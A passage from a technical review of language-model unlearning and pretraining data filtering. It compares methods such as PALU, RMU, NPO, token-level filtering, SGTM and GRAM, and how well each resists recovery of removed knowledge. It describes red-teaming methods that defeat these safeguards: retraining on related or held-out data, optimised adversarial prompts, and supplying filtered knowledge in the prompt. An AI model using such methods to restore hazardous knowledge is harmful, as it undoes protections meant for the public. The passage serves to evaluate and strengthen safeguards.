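| Task vectors | 59.0 → 63.5 | 60.9 → 70.5 | 69.0 → 76.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 → 33.0 | 17.7 → 21.5 | 50.7 → 49.4 |
| PALU | 21.0 → 11.3 | 80.4 → 67.4 | 61.9 → 47.9 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 → −16.3 | 56.5 → 39.8 | 16.1 → 10.5 |

Only PALU and attention shifting caused less forgetting on chains of facts than on direct questions in all three models, and both target particular tokens. The other methods often reduced accuracy on chains more than on direct questions. Damage to a model's reasoning also lowers its accuracy on chains, so the larger drop may not mean that these methods removed the facts more thoroughly. The results fit the concern that a narrowly targeted loss can block an answer while leaving the fact available for further reasoning steps.

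The benchmark has five other types of multi-hop question, and the results vary greatly between them. Some involve another name for the same person, a property that two people share, or a process of elimination. PALU was weakest on questions that reason backwards from a rule. Relative to the original accuracy on these questions, it caused a fall of 14.6% in the first model, a rise of 0.9% in the second and a fall of 11.6% in the third.

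These low figures may be poor evidence of how much knowledge remains. In one backward question from the Harry Potter set, the model is told that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person will not learn it, and must say what follows. A reader who had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that this person is not his student. If many of the questions supply the premises like this, a model can answer them even after completely forgetting the underlying facts.

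Qian and colleagues also applied three published recovery techniques to the unlearned models. Their finding that five methods leaked more on multi-hop questions comes from these tests, not from ordinary questioning. For those five methods (gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors, RMU and PALU), the share of apparently forgotten answers that returned was higher for multi-hop than for direct questions in 38 of 45 comparisons across three models and three techniques. Attention shifting mostly showed the opposite pattern.

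PALU was the only method with a higher recovery rate for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in all nine of its comparisons. On Qwen3-14B, its recovery rate averaged about 60% for multi-hop questions and 48% for direct ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither rate exceeded 12.9%, but the model had lost about half of its general reasoning ability, which may be why it failed to recover the answers.

Two details make PALU's results harder to interpret. In discussing the Llama model, Qian and colleagues credit PALU with a forget quality of 93.0%, but their main table gives no figure for it above 80.6%. As they define the terms of their PALU formula, it would also keep the later tokens of a sensitive span close to the original model's predictions, whereas Zhai and colleagues' original version leaves those tokens out of both losses. If the experiments followed this formula, they tested a version that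 protects part of the knowledge it is supposed to remove.

Recovery rates may also be higher for multi-hop questions simply because longer questions give a model more chances to make errors unrelated to forgetting, some of which would disappear on another attempt. Before unlearning, the three models answered about 83% of the direct questions correctly but only 61% to 66% of the multi-hop ones. Qian and colleagues do not report applying the same techniques to questions the original model had answered wrongly, which would show how often such errors disappear. Their results therefore show that failure on a multi-hop question is weak evidence of removal, but not how much of the recovered knowledge the unlearning had suppressed.

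## What further training brings back

The tests so far measured an unlearned model's answers without changing the model. In a relearning test, researchers train the model further and then test it again on the removed knowledge. If it now answers correctly, the knowledge may have stayed in the weights, or the model may have learned it from the new data. A useful test must distinguish between these explanations.

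### Recovery and new learning

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that the invented novelist Ada Quill was born in Trieste. If the model answers "Trieste" after further training on a biography that gives her birthplace, this shows only that it can learn, since a model never trained on text about Quill would do the same. But if the new text discusses her novels and never mentions Trieste, the answer probably came from weights that unlearning had left in place.

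Researchers still run the weaker kind of test, in which the model is trained again on the forget set. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of that name, reports that this makes both its method and a competing one, PDU, less effective. Since the forget set contains the answers, the result doesn't show whether either method had removed them.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave early evidence from the stronger kind of test. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Asked to complete the list of his books after unlearning, the model answered "Tensor Law". After further training on questions that mentioned only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan", a title that did not appear in the new data and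 would be very hard to guess.

More than 70% of these missing titles returned after light unlearning, and fewer returned after more extensive unlearning. In a simplified experiment, Hu, Fu and colleagues also found that a model recovered a forgotten keyword more easily when the original data had linked it closely to a keyword in the new data. This finding calls for caution about tests that use related text, because a related fact may also help a model work out the answer.

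### Facts that do not help to guess one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to which year was right. In symbols,

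$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it. A developer unlearns a set of independent facts, and a tester randomly splits them into two groups, trains the model on the first, and questions it about the second. The first group gives no information about the second, so any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge still in the weights. The method works if unlearning trained the model to answer wrongly in general, because training on some of the facts can reverse that for all of them.

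Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The tests covered gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were the years of historical events, answers to questions from the general exam MMLU, and answers to WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, and their recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that largely preserved the model's other abilities. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, much of the knowledge of historical dates came back.

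The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves about 37 of the original 45 points, so about 81% of the knowledge would remain.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that certainly still held the knowledge. They taught it the birthdays of invented people by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although unlearning had not changed the layers trained on the birthdays. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test detected the hidden knowledge.

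The results were different when the model learned random birthdays in a final round of training and unlearning could change the whole network. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%, which may be close to complete removal. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model scored near 100%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean that little of the knowledge remained.

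This matters for token-targeted unlearning because much of the evidence for it comes from TOFU, where the model also learns its facts in a final round of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. The book titles that returned in the earlier TOFU experiment show that facts learned this way can also survive unlearning, at least when it is light.

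The models in both 2024 papers are now outdated, since none had more than about 8 billion weights, but the held-out design is still in use. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied it to a method built to withstand retraining. Among models that had forgotten equally well beforehand, retraining consistently restored less accuracy when the new method had been added.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

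Relearning tests usually measure only the model's answers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) also measured how much unlearning changes a model internally and whether further training reverses the change.

The researchers collected each layer's hidden representations of the same texts before unlearning, after it, and after retraining. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction in which these representations vary, then checked whether that direction had turned and whether the average representation had moved. They also used centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall structure of the representations on a scale from 0 to 1, and Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

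They summarise the movement as a mean PCA distance. If $p_i$ is the average position of layer $i$'s representations along the original model's two main directions, with the first coordinate measured from the original average, the distance over $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert p_i^{\text{new}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\right\rVert$$

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if further training nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses too. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

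The next table gives results for Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, on scientific abstracts and computer code. Each cell shows the value before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. The WAGLE method selects influential weights to update, and is combined here with gradient ascent and a retain term.

| Unlearning | Retrained on | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | PCA distance, forget set |
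|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | Forget set | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 0 → 11.5 → 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | Forget set | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 0 → 133.2 → 104.6 |
| WAGLE | Part of retain set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 | 0 → 11.8 → 9.0 |
| WAGLE, stronger | Unrelated text | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 | 0 → 26.0 → 24.6 |

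In the first row, forget-set accuracy returned after training on the forget set, which proves little by itself. The rise in retain-set accuracy from 6.2% to 65.0% is more informative. The new data did not contain the retain texts, so unlearning must have blocked that knowledge without destroying it. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the model's output can ruin its answers while leaving the earlier layers nearly intact.

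The second model had also lost almost all its accuracy, but even training on the answers restored little of it. Its representations had moved more than ten times as far, which suggests lasting damage to the whole network. Accuracy after unlearning was therefore a poor predictor of which model could recover.

The WAGLE results come closer to what a developer wants. Retraining restored only about 9 of the 41 points lost in one case and 4 of the 51 in the other, and Xu and colleagues call these results "seemingly irreversible". But the models also lost 10 and 14 points on the retain set, and the test was easier because the retraining data did not contain the forget texts.

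The type of retraining also limits what the PCA distance can predict. The distance was nearly the same after moderate gradient ascent (11.5) and the first WAGLE run (11.8), but the gradient ascent model recovered fully and the WAGLE model did not. Xu and colleagues claim only that the distance predicts recovery when the retraining budget and data source stay fixed.

Adversarial prompts, worked examples and weight compression failed to restore collapsed models, even where further training succeeded. A model can therefore pass every prompt-based test while its knowledge remains recoverable through further training.

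### Small forget sets

Unlearning with a random 5% of the WMDP articles worked about as well as using the full forget set, but the forgetting may be less durable. Pal and colleagues took models unlearned with NPO, trained them further on unrelated tasks, and measured how much WMDP accuracy returned. All the models regained some accuracy. In some settings, including one for biology, models unlearned on a small subset regained more accuracy, and faster, than those unlearned on the full set. In other settings the difference was less clear.

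They suggest that a new training set larger than the forget set can overpower the unlearning. This may be part of the explanation, although using small subsets did not reduce the unlearning. Variety could also matter, because a model unlearned on few articles may have learned a general way of failing on the subject, which further training might undo for all the facts at once.

Targeting a few tokens does not necessarily carry the same risk as training on a small subset of documents. The subset leaves out whole documents and most of their facts, but a token-targeted method can keep every document and act on each fact, as long as its score identifies the right tokens. If it does, "Trieste" gets its own forget loss, and the model need not fail on every question about novelists.

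Wu and Zhou acknowledge that concentrating unlearning on a few tokens may leave traces elsewhere. A model that can't write "Trieste" may still link Quill with the Adriatic and the Italian language, and further training could bring back the name. PALU, which acts only on the start of each sensitive span, leaves more behind by design. Pal and colleagues' retraining experiment used random sets of whole articles and did not include the models unlearned on keywords alone, so it can't show whether those models would recover what they had lost.

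### The role of sentence structure

Structural tokens may affect relearning in another way. Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded from the BLUR benchmark that forgotten knowledge returns more readily when the text used for further training is closer to it in subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that these training datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When the amount of training was equal, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

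A further experiment, on TOFU, separated the effect of subject from that of sentence structure. The models had been trained to forget ten invented authors, and the test asked for the authors' full names. Further training on other questions about the same authors restored few names, even though the training text included them. Training on questions structured like the test questions, but about different authors, restored more. This was true for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB.

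Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar structure is the main cause of this kind of recovery. When they reworded the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning, fewer names returned, and the models forgot faster and kept more of their general ability.

These results could favour token-targeted methods. The ordinary forget loss also penalises the stock phrase that introduces each name, such as "The author's full name is". If a model fails partly because it can no longer produce that phrase, any text that restores the phrase may also restore the name. A method that spares structural tokens should avoid this weakness. But it still lowers the probability of the name after one phrase, so the suppression might work only after that phrase. Yoon and colleagues didn't test any method that selects tokens, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

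### Which token-targeted methods face this test

There is little evidence on whether further training brings back knowledge removed by methods that select or weight tokens. Wu and Zhou say they did not test TokenUnlearn against relearning, and they call such a test an important next step. Yüce and colleagues compare eight token-weighted methods, the broadest comparison described here, but their main experiments test reworded questions and do not retrain the models. LACUNA's leakage tests did not include a method that selects tokens.

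Some other studies address this question only in part. Xu and colleagues include UNDIAL among their ten methods but do not mention FUNDIAL, the variant that targets nouns. The recovery rates for PALU were averages over three techniques, so we can learn little from them about further training in particular.

Deeb and Roger provide the most direct evidence, in two small experiments. In one, they applied the forget loss only to the year in sentences such as the one about the World Health Organization. They report no significant difference from applying it to every token, both for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers. They give no figures for the comparison and do not say whether they made it before or after retraining.

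In the other, gradient ascent with a retain term gave its best results on the filtered WMDP questions when the loss covered only the answer tokens. But the unlearning text in that run had the same multiple-choice format as the test, while the main experiments used plain text. The improvement could have come from the format, the choice of tokens, or both.

It is therefore unknown whether unlearning only selected tokens makes forgetting more or less lasting. A fair experiment would unlearn the same pretrained facts in separate copies of a model, applying the same loss to all tokens in one, only to labelled tokens in another, and to an equal number of random tokens in a third. Once the copies had forgotten the facts equally well, researchers would compare them on the held-out test.

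### Whether the standard is fair

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests teach a model the knowledge they are meant to recover. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors then rose significantly, although it had never read anything about them. The model must have picked up regularities in how the questions or answers were written. If an unlearned model improved similarly, a researcher could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

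Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to adversarial prompts. They estimate that one published type of prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, while the WMDP answers it restored amount to about 1,430 bits. In their own experiment with a model that had not undergone unlearning, an optimised prompt raised the biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Pal and colleagues used this type of prompt against RMU, so some of the recovery they found may not have come from surviving knowledge. Still, a prompt with room for the answers does not necessarily contain them, and it might also help a model use what it already knows.

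The objection is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a model can gain from better guessing, and weaker for an exact book title that the model has to write itself. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment also answers it directly, because it included a model that had never been trained on the birthdays. They had no such comparison for facts learned in pretraining, since every available model had already been trained on them. Their results for those facts depend on the facts being independent of one another, which is more plausible for the years of unrelated events than for questions about biology.

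Any capable model can learn a fact from text that states it, so no unlearning method can guarantee that a model will never regain the knowledge, whatever it is later trained on. A fairer standard is that an unlearned model should gain no more from retraining than a model that never had the knowledge. For hazardous subjects, models trained on filtered data could serve as the comparison.

Even the fairer standard may be stricter than safety requires. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. Retraining is a direct threat only if outsiders can obtain the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. But the retraining test is also useful when outsiders can't retrain the model, because it can detect hidden knowledge that a future prompt might bring out. Failing to draw out the knowledge with prompts is weaker evidence that it is gone,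 because nobody can try every prompt.

It remains unclear whether unlearning can meet the standard. The birthday results suggest that it sometimes can for facts added late in training, but the results for pretrained facts were poor. Newer methods reduce recovery but have not been shown to stop it. *RepSelect* (2026) found a similar weakness in unlearning a behavioural tendency rather than a set of facts. Rival methods matched RepSelect's selectivity before retraining but had almost no resistance to retraining.

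Passing the test would not prove removal either. Deeb and Roger note that if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs facts that a tester can separate, which rules out skills such as programming. It would be equally hard to apply to a hazardous procedure with interdependent steps, because retraining on some steps could help the model work out those held back.

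## Removing the tokens before or during training

Further training brought back much of what unlearning had suppressed, and unlearning worked worst on facts that models had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they process most of their text. Before pretraining begins, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the facts at all. Many developers already filter their training text for this purpose, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by an AI policy research organisation, lists filtering among five current safeguard practices. Most filters discard whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested one that discards individual tokens.

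### The same labels in a different loss

Suppose that $z_t$ is 1 for every token that carries unwanted knowledge and 0 for every other token. Token-targeted unlearning applies a forget loss to the tokens marked 1, which lowers their probability. A token filter leaves them out of the ordinary training loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t (1-z_t)\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

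In "Ada Quill was reportedly born in Trieste", the filter would drop the loss term for "Trieste" and keep the rest. If it did the same wherever her birthplace appeared, the model would not learn the fact, so neither a reworded question nor a chain of related facts could bring it out. There would also be no need to search the model's weights for it.

Some mistakes also do less harm with filtering than with unlearning. If the filter wrongly drops "in" from the sentence about Quill's birthplace, the model still learns the word from millions of other sentences, whereas an unlearning method that selects "in" lowers its probability. But if the filter overlooks another page that gives the birthplace, the model learns the fact from that page.

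### From keywords to spans

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. By their classifier's count, about 77% of the documents contain medical tokens. A document filter flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Discarding whole documents therefore loses much non-medical text and still leaves medical tokens in many of the rest.

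Short passages can be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, and that its developers could still get some basic French out of it.

To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden representation $h$ of a token as a sum of simpler parts:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j\,d_j$$

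Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, called a latent, and $a_j$ measures how active that latent is on the token. Training keeps most of the $a_j$ at zero, so only a few of the thousands of latents are active at once. Many of them each respond to one recognisable subject, such as drug names.

Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, built for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second classified each description as medical or not. They discarded latents whose descriptions fitted badly, which left 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to any adjacent token on which at least one medical latent was active, and repeated this step until no labels changed.

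The spreading step turns keywords into spans. In "insert the catheter", a keyword list would mark only the last word, but the whole phrase is the instruction. The same step could mark "before" in "an hour before breakfast", which a noun mask would miss.

Running the autoencoder over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a less compute-intensive classifier on 8.2 million tokens. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million weights each, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of "virus" to determine whether a passage concerns illness or computers. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, which combines the share of marked tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier marks. A classifier built on a larger general-purpose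 model scored 0.812.

They applied the labels through loss masking and removal. Loss masking follows the equation above, so the model reads medical tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a marker for hidden text. Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but a model can learn from words it only reads. If "Trieste" stays in the text and the next sentence mentions the Adriatic, the model may still learn to connect Quill with the sea.

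### How much medicine the models learned

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and gave each an amount of text suited to its size. They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in compute:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute that training on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The token-removal model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

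The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned, which is different from how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. The exact figure may depend on extrapolation, because compute in such a series grows roughly with the square of model size. One seven-thousandth of the largest budget would therefore suit a model of about 22 million weights, while the smallest model in the main series had 61 million.

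For a stricter comparison of token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text each filter removed between 3% and 50%, using models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

The 1.8-billion-weight models were also tested on exam questions, because a method that acts directly on the training loss has an advantage in a test that measures loss. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. The filtered models' written answers were often fluent but wrong. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model, which had learned that "cold" means low temperature but not that it is an illness, described a cold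 as "characterized by a lack of heat".

### Retraining a filtered model

Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The model unlearned with RMU needed the least text. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, the loss-masking model 3 times and the token-removal model 13 times. Before this retraining, RMU had seemed the most thorough method because its model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the token-removal model. Much of that difference disappeared within a few training steps.

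This test, unlike one with held-out facts, measures how much training a filtered model needs to catch up, because the new text itself contains medical information.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test on models of up to 1 billion weights and found a much smaller advantage for token removal. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

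| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU was a stronger baseline here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered documents. Their models were also smaller than the largest ones in the earlier study. Both studies found that token removal lasts longer than document filtering, but its thirteenfold lead over RMU clearly depends on the set-up.

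Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds a forget loss to pretraining. It filters out medical documents, then takes one gradient-ascent step on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but here it did limited damage, perhaps because ordinary training continued between the steps. At 1 billion weights, DETER needed about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone.

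Glarou and Jaggi also tried restricting the gradient-ascent steps to tokens that a classifier had labelled medical. This is the closest available test of whether targeting tokens makes forgetting more or less lasting. In the smallest model, restoring medical knowledge took 3.05 times as much retraining after ascent on whole documents as after filtering alone, and 2.43 and 2.94 times as much after two token-level versions. Targeting tokens therefore reduced the damage to biology but made medicine easier to restore. They suggest that errors in the token labels may explain part of the difference. The experiment used a very small model during pretraining, so the result may not apply to unlearning in a finished model.

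None of these methods prevented recovery. Even the 2.09 million tokens that DETER required are only about 0.01% of the text the model processed in pretraining.

### Refusing what the model does not know

A developer may want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of inventing answers. Earlier research on toxic language had suggested that filtering makes this refusal harder to train, because a model must have seen some of the unwanted text to recognise it.

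Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

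Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish text like its training data from text unlike it. Recognising toxicity is harder, since the words are familiar and only their use is harmful. If so, the model should also struggle to make distinctions within the missing subject. In a test on models with 61 million weights, simple classifiers were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease when they used the representations of token-filtered models rather than those of unfiltered ones. Developers could therefore find it hard to train such a model to refuse questions about one medical field and discuss another.

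### Errors in the labels

The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels contained errors of their own. To measure how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share $r$ of the classifier's labels before training. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the error rate becomes

$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

With $a=0.89$, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but they mattered less once it was high.

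A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by making it mark more tokens, which catches more medical text but also discards more harmless text. Larger models can then learn harmless subjects from the text that remains. But heavier filtering reduced performance on every subject in these experiments, so the approach needs more training compute. Delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

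Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents marked tokens only slightly less accurately than those trained on labels for individual tokens. A larger token classifier could outperform the weaker classifier that had supplied its labels, while a larger document classifier could not. This matters for hazardous subjects, where experts may be able to label documents but not every token, and where a suitable autoencoder may not exist.

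### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to deal with label errors. Its method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), trains the model on the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it to weights that the developer later deletes. SGTM is a form of gradient routing, in which a text's label determines which weights the text can change.

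SGTM divides the weights into a small forget part $\theta_f$ and a much larger retain part $\theta_r$. For text labelled as unwanted, a training step changes only the first:

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L},\qquad \theta_r\leftarrow\theta_r$$

For some of the text labelled as harmless, the model runs with $\theta_f$ set to zero, so it learns to work without those weights. The remaining text trains all the weights normally. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently. Shilov and colleagues labelled whole articles, but gradient routing can also use labels on single tokens.

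A test used SGTM to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units were reserved for biology. The test compared the result with two document filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

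| Method | Retraining steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak document filter | 325 |
| Strict document filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM resisted retraining for as long as the strict filter, even though its model had trained on the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter discarded. It also had a higher loss on biology than either filter when the models were equally good at other subjects. However, it slowed training by as much as wasting about 5% to 6% of the compute would. Some of its resistance may also be due to the model being slightly weaker. Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, at the same level of general ability as SGTM's. When they retrained it, it recovered at about the same pace as SGTM in the later stages.

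The main advantage over filtering is with mislabelled text. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the forget weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

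$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007$$

With a filter, the leakage would be 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In this series, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

This may be because, according to gradient measurements, once the forget weights had been trained on labelled Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the same weights. Researchers call this effect absorption. It depends on the unlabelled text resembling the labelled text, and that resemblance is much more certain for texts in the same language than for texts about a hazardous procedure that shares its vocabulary with ordinary science.

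### Hazardous subjects and larger models

Two studies from 2026 extended these methods to fields closer to the real concern. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a form of gradient routing called GRAM. It adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, and the developer can switch the modules on or off separately. In an 800-million-weight model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language.

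Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject with a compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same loss on that subject. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject's text as well as an ordinary model. When every text had a label, GRAM performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, the ratio for subjects the model was not supposed to know was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even GRAM's ratio was far from zero, partly because a model can predict much technical prose from its general knowledge of language and science.

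Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion weights. As size increased, both GRAM and filtering left a larger gap on the removed subjects, and a small, fixed amount of retraining closed less of it. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with a dangerous task. The researchers also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on GRAM, called the results preliminary and said it had not used the method in any production model.

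In the second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models, which had 8 million to 3 billion weights, performed worse on viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and largely kept their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But further training restored the lost performance, for only about 80 US dollars of computing time even in the largest model.

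That result matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study. Protein models are smaller than leading language models and process a different kind of data, so the study's estimate of the resources needed to recover filtered knowledge does not apply directly to language models. However, the effect of filtering a hazardous subject grew with scale, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine, and recovery still took few resources.

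Evidence from language models on hazardous subjects is more favourable, but it comes from filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues on a model of 6.9 billion weights, in which filtering was ten times more robust to retraining than the leading safeguards applied after pretraining. No published test has applied Rathi and Radford's token filter to a hazardous subject or to a model above 1.8 billion weights. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

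### Influential tokens and missing context

The developer wants to remove the tokens that teach the model medicine, but a subject classifier marks the tokens that express medical knowledge, and these are not always the same. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the classifier may miss some highly influential tokens because they don't look medical. For example, a general lesson in interpreting test results could help a model with diagnosis.

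Researchers can try to measure each token's influence directly. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's performance back to individual training tokens. In a model of 7 billion weights, filtering out tokens by their measured influence on biosecurity questions raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. This shows that some tokens matter much more than others, which the unlearning experiments without a random control could not establish. It does not show how many of the influential tokens a subject classifier would have missed.

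A token's influence on what the model learns is also different from how much the loss on that token rises after removal. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, loss rose mainly on a sparse set of words specific to the subject. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM raised loss broadly across biology tokens, rather than sharply on a few. These measurements show which tokens the model predicts worse after removal, but not which tokens it had learned the subject from.

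Even perfect filtering would not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. A model that has never learned about a drug can still read its leaflet and answer questions about the dose. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering fails when the prompt contains the filtered knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining removal with other safeguards, such as refusal training or classifiers that check the conversation.

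Filtering can also damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token removal had a larger effect on medicine than document filtering did, but it also made correct answers to biology questions harder for the model to predict. The problem may be worse for hazardous subjects, where the boundary is less clear. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that found 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Using it would discard over 8% of the training data. A model without virology is also of little use to a vaccine laboratory, so to serve one, the developer would have to train a second model or use something like GRAM.

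### Keeping the knowledge behind a control token

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removal altogether because they think a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it should withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, is named after a special control token that the developer inserts into the training text to mark whole sentences. It does not select individual tokens.

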